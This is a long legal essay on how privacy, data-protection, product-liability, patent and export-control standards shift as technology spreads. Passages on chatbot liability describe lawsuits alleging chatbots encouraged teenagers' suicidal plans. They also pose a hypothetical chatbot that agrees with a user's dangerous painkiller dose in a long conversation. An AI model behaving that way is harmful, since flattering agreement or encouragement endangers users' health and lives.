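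In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet looked into Michael Riley's greenhouse, which was missing some roof panels. Four justices ruled against Riley because anyone could legally fly a helicopter there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, thought his reasonable expectation of privacy depended on whether people regularly flew that low. She ruled against him because he had not shown that they didn't.

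The Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) concerned a thermal imager that two federal agents pointed at Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, from a vehicle across the street in January 1992. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building and much warmer than the neighbours' homes, which suggested that someone inside was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

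Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the scan was a search. Under the ruling, police carry out a search if they use technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it. Scalia intended this rule to preserve the degree of privacy that Americans had when they adopted the amendment, which is a fixed standard. But he limited the ruling to technology that is "not in general public use", so its protection can shrink as a technology spreads.

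Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, predicted that the protection would disappear once thermal imagers became common. He found this perverse because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment gets easier to obtain. He also complained that the majority did not say how much use was enough to end the protection. Manufacturers had already made thousands of thermal imagers, and anyone could rent one by phone. Scalia replied in a footnote that this objection was really to *Ciraolo*, where the majority had relied on flying being routine. He saw no need to reconsider that point because thermal imaging was clearly not routine.

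Scalia's reply did not refute Stevens's prediction. In 2014 FLIR began selling a thermal camera that attaches to a phone, for about $350, and homeowners now use such cameras to find draughts. A court that applied the "general public use" condition literally might allow police to scan a house today with a device much like the one in *Kyllo*. The ruling does not require that result, because Scalia wrote that the rule applies "at least" where a technology is uncommon, which leaves open what happens when it is common.

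### Phones that everyone carries

Mobile phones could have weakened privacy in the same way. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court had decided that people who give information to a bank or phone company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. By 2018 almost every American adult carried a mobile phone, and phone companies recorded which cell sites each phone connected to. By the reasoning of the aerial cases, people could hardly expect their location to stay private when nearly everyone revealed theirs to a phone company all day.

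In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of five drew the opposite conclusion. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained phone location records that placed Timothy Carpenter near the scene. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people cannot take part in modern life without a phone, so they do not really choose to share where they are. He added that before the digital age, following a suspect for weeks was so expensive that police rarely did it, so people expected not to be tracked that way, and a cheap new method should not take that expectation away.

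Under the condition in *Kyllo*, privacy protection weakens as a device for watching other people becomes more common, but under *Carpenter* it strengthens as more people come to depend on a device. People depend on smartphones and can also use them to watch others, so a court has to decide which use matters in a given case.

*Chatrie* took the second approach further. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a boundary officers draw around a crime scene. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google found 19 devices within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery, gave police further data on nine of them, and then named three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone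 had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that obtaining two hours of Chatrie's location data was a search. *Carpenter* had settled the question only for seven or more days of records. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, Gorsuch agreed with the result, and three dissented. The government had argued that Location History was optional, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Its lawyer suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of active account holders had done so.

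Kagan rejected a test based on the number of users. She asked what percentage would be enough, and whether people would lose their protection if a popular feature went out of fashion. A feature might also be nearly universal in one age group and rare in the others. Neither a phone user nor a police officer could know in advance where the line was. These objections apply to almost any constitutional standard that moves with current practice, although Kagan's own reasoning still relies on the fact that nine in ten Americans own a smartphone. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

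The ruling does not ban geofence warrants. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was specific enough. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have found parts of the warrant invalid because it set no criteria for choosing which phones to examine more closely. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 devices and cut the list only because Google insisted. The ruling will affect Google less than it would have in 2019. Since July 2025 the company has kept Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

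Opinions differ on how far the decision reaches beyond phone location data. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent of an upheaval in search law, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*. Kagan compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars stored on a company's servers, which suggests police will find it harder to get any of these without a warrant.

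### Number plates, drones and faces

Licence-plate readers are cameras that record the plate, time and place of every passing car. One camera records only what any pedestrian could see, and the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. A dense network of cameras, however, can record weeks of a person's movements. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court of Massachusetts decided that using four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod was not a search, but that using enough cameras in enough places might be.

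Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 license plate readers. Two residents sued, and one, Lee Schmidt, learned that the network had logged his car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day. By comparison, *Carpenter* involved 101 location points a day, and Google's service typically records 720. A federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026. *Chatrie*, decided five months later, weakens the argument that a small amount of tracking is not a search, but Kagan also stressed that people carry phones indoors, where plate readers do not track them. If courts keep considering how complete a picture the tracking gives, each new camera brings the use of a network closer to being a search.

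Drones raise the question in *Florida v. Riley* again. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, the height at which the helicopter flew in that case. If O'Connor's approach is right, every hobbyist who flies a drone over a suburb makes it a little easier for police to do the same. A Michigan appeals court resisted this in 2021, when it held that a township needed a warrant to photograph a home from a drone in a dispute over stored cars, but the state's supreme court later decided the case on other grounds. In 2024 the Alaska Supreme Court went further in a case about a greenhouse that officers had photographed from a plane through a zoom lens. The state argued that small planes are so common in Alaska that residents must expect passengers to look down. The court disagreed because a passenger's chance glimpse differs from an officer's deliberate study of the yard. It relied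 on Alaska's constitution, so the decision does not bind other states.

Face recognition is moving from police databases into household products. In 2024 two Harvard students showed that camera glasses, a face search engine and a language model could together give the name of a stranger on the street. In late 2025 Amazon's Ring began offering American customers a doorbell feature that recognises familiar faces. The US Supreme Court has not decided whether police need a warrant to identify people by face recognition. Under *Katz*, people have no protection for what they knowingly expose to the public. That would favour the police, though a face reveals less than a name and a record of past movements. The more often strangers use such products on each other, the stronger the argument that people can no longer reasonably expect anonymity in a crowd. Under a 2008 Illinois law, however, a company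 needs written consent to collect a scan of someone's face, no matter how common the practice becomes.

### Do court rulings change what people expect?

Lucky timing helped Kugler and Strahilevitz test the circularity objection. In June 2014 the Supreme Court was about to decide *Riley v. California*, a different case from the one about the greenhouse. The issue was whether police needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they had just arrested. Lower courts had often allowed such searches without one. On June 25 the justices unanimously held that police need a warrant, and the decision led the evening news on two national networks.

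Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed 700 Americans two weeks before the decision, 751 a week after it, 1,399 after a year and 1,294 after two years. Each survey used a new sample, weighted to match the population. Participants imagined an arrest and various searches of the person's phone and belongings. For each search, they rated how far the arrested person could expect privacy, on a scale from 1 to 5, and said whether police needed a warrant.

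| Answers | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected privacy from phone searches (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The ruling slightly changed people's answers about phone searches, but the effect was gone within a year. The change appeared only among the 40% of respondents who had heard of the decision. They thought 77% of the phone searches needed a warrant, compared with 68% among everyone else. Expectations about physical searches and GPS tracking stayed the same. Similarly, participants in a survey that Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher published in 1993 still found police searches of bank records highly intrusive long after the courts had approved them.

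The design has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. *Riley* expanded privacy, whereas the circularity objection is mainly about governments that reduce it. Many participants already believed that police needed a warrant, so their answers had less room to change. Two years may also be too short, because people could adjust over a decade or more as they notice what the police do. Kugler and Strahilevitz reply that nobody could separate such a slow effect from everything else that happens in a decade.

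The surveys are also a test of court rulings, not of technology. Still, some answers drifted downward over the two years. The average rating for whether it would violate people's privacy if police switched on a suspect's webcam fell from 4.03 to 3.75, and the rating for face recognition at the Super Bowl fell from 2.67 to 2.47. Neither had changed a week after the decision, so *Riley* was probably not the cause. The falls are small, but they are what one would expect if people were slowly getting used to surveillance.

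Technology may change the law mainly through judges' assumptions about common practice, rather than through public opinion. In *Ciraolo* and *Florida v. Riley*, the justices looked at how often people flew, not at surveys, to infer what homeowners could expect. If judges reason this way, protection can shrink as a device spreads even if the public's expectations don't change. Surveys would then slow the loss of protection by showing judges that people still object.

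### Restoring the old balance

The law professor Orin Kerr offered a different explanation in a 2011 *Harvard Law Review* article. He argued that when technology changes, judges try to keep the balance of power between police and suspects about where it was. If a new tool makes evidence much easier to get, they tighten the rules, and if it makes evidence much harder to get, they loosen them. He calls this equilibrium adjustment. For example, cars let smugglers move contraband quickly, and in 1925 the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect it held contraband. When wiretaps and hidden microphones gave police an advantage, the Court tightened the rules in *Katz*.

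On Kerr's theory, legal rules change to preserve an earlier balance of power. This fits *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* well. Gorsuch asked in *Chatrie* why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer could follow the same person for two hours without a warrant. One answer, on Kerr's theory, is that officers can follow only a few people, while a database covers everyone.

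Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in 2014 that following a car covertly with a team of officers cost about $275 an hour, while tracking it for a day with a GPS device cost about $10 an hour. They proposed treating a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new method violates reasonable expectations of privacy. AI may pass that threshold by making recordings cheaper to analyse. Suppose a city has 100 street cameras, which produce 2,400 hours of video a day. Paying people $30 an hour to watch it all would cost $72,000 a day, so nobody does. If software can do it for $1 an hour, the cost falls to $2,400 a day without any new cameras.

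Critics doubt that judges can find the old balance. The law professor David Sklansky argued in 2015 that courts cannot settle modern privacy questions by trying to preserve the amount of privacy that existed at some earlier time. Americans in 1791 had no professional police forces to fear, but they also had little privacy from neighbours, so the baseline depends on which feature of the period a court considers. The aerial cases are another difficulty, because planes let officers see over fences that would have blocked their view from the ground, and the justices did not tighten the rules in response.

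Courts also adjust late. Seven years passed between the Midlothian robbery and the decision in *Chatrie*, and by then Google had stopped holding the data. Police used geofence warrants throughout those years, and some lower courts ruled that obtaining a few hours of data was not a search. If AI tools change every few months, police may stop using a technique before the justices hear a case about it.

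### Where better technology widens the law

European Union data protection law applies a standard that usually becomes stricter as technology improves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Under its preamble, courts and companies must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the holder of the data or by anyone else, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. Removing names from a file therefore takes it outside the law only as long as nobody could reasonably work out who the people are.

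Suppose a company holds survey answers from 10,000 people, along with their jobs, towns and hobbies but not their names. If an investigator needs 20 hours at €50 an hour to identify one person, identifying them all would cost €10 million, and nobody is likely to try. If a language model can do it for €2 a person, the total falls to €20,000. The answers may then have become personal data, even though the company has not changed the file. If so, the company would need a legal basis for keeping them, and the respondents could gain rights such as access and erasure.

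Language models have become much better at this kind of matching. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their method linked up to 68% of pseudonymous online accounts to the right person, with 90% of its matches correct. The best method without language models linked almost none. Years of online posts contain more clues than a short survey, so the result does not mean that every file without names can be matched to a person.

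In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for whoever holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, replaced their names with codes, and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the Board had not told people that Deloitte would receive them. The Court held that the Board had to tell them, because that duty depended on whether the Board itself could identify people when it collected the comments.

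When a legal definition widens without being amended, people may push to narrow it. The law professor Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection could become "the law of everything", with duties so broad that nobody could meet them. In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another company could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went well beyond the court's rulings and would weaken protection.

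The proposal would narrow the law at first, but the standard would still shift. If capable models are cheap and freely available, a company that cannot identify anyone this year may be able to next year without collecting any new data. A legal ban on identification could slow this shift. In a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it.

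## State of the art defences since 1978

Legal duties in many areas, including data protection, depend on what technology can do. Safety law often expresses this with the phrase "state of the art", which also appears in the EU's AI Act. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, Germany's constitutional court separated three meanings of the phrase. A company can satisfy one, such as accepted practice, while falling far short of another, such as the most advanced knowledge.

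### A reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders can produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to revoke the permit. German law allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology.

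In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear law and compared three formulas that legislatures use to keep up with technology. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials and courts only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but the law lags behind new developments. If it refers to the state of technology, it also covers methods that are not yet generally recognised, but the facts are harder for courts to establish. The nuclear law used the most demanding formula, which adds the state of science. According to the full German judgment, if science calls for a precaution that engineers cannot yet build, the authorities must refuse the licence.

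| Formula | Who moves the anchor | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Most practitioners in the field | After a method has proved itself in use and the majority has accepted it, often years later |
| State of technology | The engineers and firms that lead the field | When a better method works |
| State of science and technology | Researchers | When they establish a danger or a remedy, even if no firm can act on it yet |

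German and EU safety law now use the three formulas well beyond nuclear power. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety and technical standards, describes how EU guidance applies the state of technology to machinery. Manufacturers must use the most effective solution generally on the market at a reasonable cost, but need not use solutions still under development. A price cut can therefore raise this requirement without any new invention. Written technical standards change more slowly, and KAN cites a 1998 ruling in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court accepted that a published standard may lag behind even accepted practice.

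The constitutional judges preferred to tie safety law to a standard that could change over time. They argued that rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and protection, and that officials can adjust safety measures more easily than parliament can. They accepted some legal uncertainty in return. They also limited how far the law could drift without a decision, since the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider a policy if new developments call its basis into question.

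### Defects that nobody could have found

The state of knowledge also limits liability in EU product law. Under a 1985 directive, producers must pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took care. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a producer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the development risk defence.

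A 1976 draft of the directive had rejected the defence. Supporters of the defence argued that makers who had to pay either way would have less reason to research their products. That argument is doubtful, because a maker that finds a defect early avoids paying for the injuries the defect would have caused.

The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 worded the defence differently. A producer could avoid liability if a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into negligence, since a firm could win by showing that it took its industry's standard precautions.

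In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice confirmed that an industry's practices and safety standards do not determine whether the defence succeeds. The producer must prove that the most advanced knowledge of the time, in any industrial sector, would not have revealed the defect. The Commission still lost because no British court had yet interpreted the Act in a way that conflicted with the directive, and the Act required courts to follow the directive.

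The judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible, and left national courts to work out what that means. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro had advised them that one isolated scientific opinion warning of a danger was enough to end the defence, because the danger was then no longer unforeseeable. But he would not expect a European producer to know of a study that a researcher in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal.

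AI makes Tesauro's exception smaller. Search tools and language models can find and translate an obscure article in minutes, so much more of the world's research is accessible now than in 1997. AI tools also let makers discover more flaws. Both changes narrow the defence without any amendment to the law. The large number of machine-written papers has the opposite effect, since a court may doubt that a warning was accessible if nobody could have picked it out from thousands of others.

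### The new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text applied the new law to products sold after that date and the old law to products sold before it, so neither covered products sold on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The new directive counts software as a product, including software that a company runs on its own servers, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, though ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this liability covers harm to people but not money the agent loses. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for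 it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges take the general public's point of view when deciding what people are entitled to expect. They consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, who will use it and whether it keeps learning after sale. A product does not become defective just because a better one appears. This slows drift in the safety standard, although the public may become entitled to more safety once better products are normal.

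Under the 1985 law, the relevant knowledge was whatever existed when the product went into circulation, so the standard for each product was fixed at that point. The new law also counts knowledge that emerges while the product remains within the maker's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps that control while the service runs, and each new finding about chatbots weakens its defence. It can also be liable for a defect that arises after release if the cause is an update or, as the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes, the lack of one. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that products released before the new law's start date may come under it if they are substantially modified or updated afterwards.

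Releasing a model's weights could have the opposite effect. The developer cannot update copies that other people run, so a court might decide that its control ended on release day and ignore what researchers learned later. If so, developers would be least liable for the models whose flaws are hardest to correct.

Member states may depart from the development risk defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, so makers are liable there even for defects nobody could have found. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A state that wants a new exception must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it and notify the Commission. A government could in principle remove the defence for companion chatbots, for example.

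Directives take effect through national laws, and many governments were late in passing them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three states that had completed their laws: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament and were on course to adopt them in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

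The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its maker liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is enough. The new product liability directive already covers software as well as phone chargers, so the dispute is mainly about what that directive leaves out, such as purely financial losses.

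### Custom or feasibility in American law

American product law varies by state, and lawyers there have long disagreed about whether "state of the art" means custom or feasibility. The Texas Supreme Court faced the question in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). In 1973 Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a submerged stump and threw him into the water. The boat circled back with its motor still running, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out. Such switches were just coming onto the market at the time.

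The majority held that state of the art means what was technically and economically feasible when the boat was sold, not what boat makers customarily did. It then upheld a verdict for the seller because the jury had heard evidence that kill switches were not yet available. A dissenting judge argued that the switch was so simple that the industry could have fitted it earlier, and that the seller had proved only custom. The two sides used the same definition but still disagreed, because the absence of a device from the market can suggest either that it was not feasible or that the industry neglected it.

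The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law lists three meanings of state of the art that closely match the German formulas, and calls the confusion "unfortunate". Its own test avoids the phrase. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must have been practical at the time of sale, but no firm needs to have used it.

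This test probably becomes stricter for AI developers as capable models spread. A plaintiff's expert can download an open-weight model, add a safeguard, and measure how many dangerous answers it prevents and what it costs. Without such models, the expert would need access to the developer's own system or have to ask the jury to trust a prediction.

### What users expect of a chatbot

An older American test is based on the consumer's point of view instead of the designer's. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the community's common knowledge would expect. In the commentary's example, good whiskey passes the test because everybody knows that it makes people drunk, but whiskey with a dangerous amount of a toxic impurity fails.

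If everyone learns that chatbots invent facts, this consumer expectations test therefore gives little help to a user who relies on an invented fact, and companies have a reason to publicise their products' flaws. Since *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's courts have reserved the test for products that people know well enough to have formed assumptions about their safety. In other cases, jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits. As chatbots become part of daily life, judges can more easily let jurors apply the expectations test, but by then jurors may expect frequent errors.

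The facts of two rulings on chatbot errors explain their different outcomes better than a fall in expectations of accuracy would. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted another page on the airline's site. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation, finding that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Fifteen months later, the court in the *Walters* libel case expected a reader to doubt ChatGPT. Air Canada was describing its own policy to a customer, while the journalist in *Walters* already knew that ChatGPT made things up. Neither case was about product liability.

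Product liability suits over chatbots have mostly concerned rare, serious failures rather than everyday errors. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's suit against the company behind the Character.AI app to proceed, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The app carried notices that the characters were not real, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider how much the notices mattered. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025 after the suicide of a 16-year-old, the parents rely on both the consumer expectations test and the risk-benefit test. They argue that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicidal plans. People who have learned to check a chatbot's dates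 and citations have not accepted that it may encourage suicide. Familiarity probably lowers expectations much more for common errors than for rare and serious ones.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applying European product liability law ruled for patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for a time no test could detect it. The judge held that patients were still entitled to expect clean blood, because the public had not known of and accepted the risk. He also rejected the development risk defence, since the risk was known even though nobody could tell which bags were infected.

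A developer whose chatbot invents facts is in a similar position, knowing that some answers will be wrong but not which ones. The ruling allows expectations to fall if the public as a whole knows and accepts a risk. But warning users is not enough, because under the new directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

### One paper that every firm ignores

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In March a free online journal reports that, after about 200 messages in a conversation, this chatbot and its rivals stop correcting users who are wrong about medicine doses. Repeating the safety instructions every 50 messages solves the problem in tests and adds 1% to running costs. Every firm ignores the article. In October a user mentions a dangerous dose of a painkiller during a very long conversation. The chatbot agrees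 with it, and the user suffers liver damage.

| Standard | Result for the company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules | Complies | Most firms do the same |
| State of technology | Probably falls short | The remedy works in tests, though the company can argue that it is still experimental |
| State of science and technology | Falls short from March | The danger is established, and this would be so even without a remedy |
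| 1985 development risk defence, if it still applied | Probably fails | One long test conversation would have revealed the defect in January |
| 2024 development risk defence | Fails | The company still controlled the chatbot when the article appeared |
| American evidence of custom | Helps, without deciding the case | Others also ignored the article |
| Reasonable alternative design | Probably loses | The remedy is cheap and effective, but the company can argue that it was unknown in January |
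| Consumer expectations | Probably loses | Few users know that corrections stop in long conversations |

Only the reading based on accepted practice clearly protects the company, and it does so because the whole industry made the same mistake. Learned Hand rejected that excuse from the tugboat industry.

The entry for the 1985 defence rests on the requirement that the producer prove nobody *could* have discovered the defect. Proving that nobody had is not enough. An article that appears after release can therefore still hurt the company by showing that methods available at release could have found the problem. If the researchers had needed a technique invented in February, the company would probably keep the 1985 defence and lose the 2024 one.

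The article could also be wrong. Suppose that, before the October injury, two later studies failed to find the effect. Under Tesauro's view that one isolated warning is enough, the article would still count against the company, whereas an engineer who followed the state of technology could reasonably wait. Rules that refer to advanced knowledge react fastest to real dangers but also react to false alarms.

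### Ordinary skill in patent law

Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", meaning a typical worker in the field who knows the earlier publications. The rule dates to *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on clay and porcelain door knobs because a skilled mechanic could have substituted those materials for wood or metal. As ordinary workers become more capable, more inventions become obvious and patents become harder to get.

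In 2019 the law professor Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* that AI will keep raising the bar for patenting an invention. American courts judge the level of skill in a field by five factors, such as the education of people in the field and the speed of innovation. Abbott would add the technologies those people use. Once researchers in a field normally rely on machines that can invent, he would make the skilled person such a machine. An examiner would establish how widely the field uses inventive machines, choose one that represents the average worker, and decide whether the invention would be obvious to it. Applicants would have to disclose when a machine had done an inventor's work, so that the patent office could tell when machines had become standard.

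Judges and examiners can hardly imagine what a machine would find obvious, so Abbott suggests testing whether standard machines can reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. Suppose a common model reproduces the invention in 3 of 100 attempts, at $5 an attempt. A competitor could expect to get there for about $170, which sounds easy only if the competitor could recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The model must also not have learned from the patent application. Abbott expects this test to be more predictable than the present one and to set a better standard, but a reviewer for the patent law blog Written Description (2018) was not sure that either benefit was clear.

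Abbott accepts that every invention may eventually be obvious to commonly used computers. He sees little loss in that, because society would no longer need patents to encourage inventing. In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) treats the same prospect as a threat to the viability of the patent system. Their disagreement depends partly on what patents are meant to fund. If a model can propose a drug molecule for a few dollars, no reward is needed for the idea, but somebody still has to fund the clinical trials. Abbott responds that other mechanisms might fund them at a lower cost.

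Some objections are narrower. Burk (2021) quotes the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses, who holds that technological change causes legal problems that are "relatively rare and quite specific". The US patent office's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarised earlier public comments. Some people argued that a machine is not a "person", so AI should not affect the standard. Others agreed that widely available AI would raise the level of skill, but warned that it had not reached every field. The office took no position. It also asked what to do about AI-generated publications, which could make inventions unpatentable even if no human had read the publications.

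The USPTO has not changed the standard since. At a webinar on April 29, 2026, a senior official said that the office was monitoring what a skilled person with AI tools can do and might issue guidance, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026). For now, officials require developers to build the conventional skilled person into the AI tools the office is developing for its examiners, Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*.

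AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers, has proposed that the skilled person should be assumed to use AI only if the average person in the field would be expected to. AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* restates this definition and notes that the office's November 2025 guidance on inventorship set no standard for inventiveness. Because the AIPPI definition depends on what people in the field do, a powerful model that anyone can download would not raise the standard for inventiveness until ordinary researchers had adopted it. The date of the patent application also limits drift. US examiners and courts judge obviousness as of the filing date, so AI tools that became common in 2026 cannot make an invention from a 2020 application obvious.

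## Export controls that follow availability, 1979 to 2026

Governments also restrict which technologies companies may sell abroad, and they often loosen these restrictions once a technology becomes common. The United States requires a licence to export many goods that have both civilian and military uses, such as fast computers, to make them harder for rival armies to get. But if a rival can buy an equivalent from a Japanese or French firm, refusing the licence loses an American company a sale without making anyone safer.

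Congress wrote this reasoning into the Export Administration Act of 1979 under the name *foreign availability*. The Commerce Department had to keep checking whether other countries supplied the goods it controlled. If they supplied enough goods of high enough quality to make a licence requirement ineffective, the department had to drop the requirement for as long as that supply lasted. The president could overrule this on national security grounds, but then had to try to persuade the supplying countries to stop.

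The foreign availability standard moved with foreign supply, but slowly, because an official had to investigate and make a finding before anything changed. A control that had been lifted could also return if the foreign supply disappeared.

### Encryption on sale to everyone

In the early 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters could generally sell only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods, but he ordered officials not to apply the foreign availability rules to it. He reasoned that exports could do harm even if comparable products were on sale abroad.

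This policy lasted just over three years. Foreign firms sold stronger products, and faster computers made short keys easier to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length after a single review.

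The present exemption covers *mass-market* products. Sellers must offer them to the public without restriction, for instance in shops or online, and customers must be able to install them without much help but not easily alter the encryption. The exemption doesn't require a comparison with foreign products. A program with very strong encryption qualifies if it is sold like any other software, probably because no licensing officer could check all the buyers.

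### Faster computers and a rising limit

The government required a licence to export a computer if its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), exceeded a fixed threshold. From 1996 the threshold depended on which of four tiers the destination belonged to. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| When the limit changed or the president announced it | Civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) | Military buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
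|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. By the end of that period, it was nearly a thousand times its 1993 level.

As computers get faster, a fixed speed limit on exports covers more ordinary machines. In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough that the controls covered exports to some buyers, and Apple's advertising showed it surrounded by tanks. Each increase in the limit exempted the machines then on sale, but within a year or two new ones reached the higher limit.

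Buyers could also get around the limit by linking small computers into a cluster. The law required the president to justify each increase to Congress, and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) reviewed the justifications for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. One such cluster was in India, a third-tier country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure.

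When President George W. Bush raised the limit again in 2002, GAO argued that the increase was too early. The administration had predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS, built around 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, made such a machine and that several others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. The Commerce Department had not done a foreign availability assessment, and senior officials told GAO that it lacked the resources for one.

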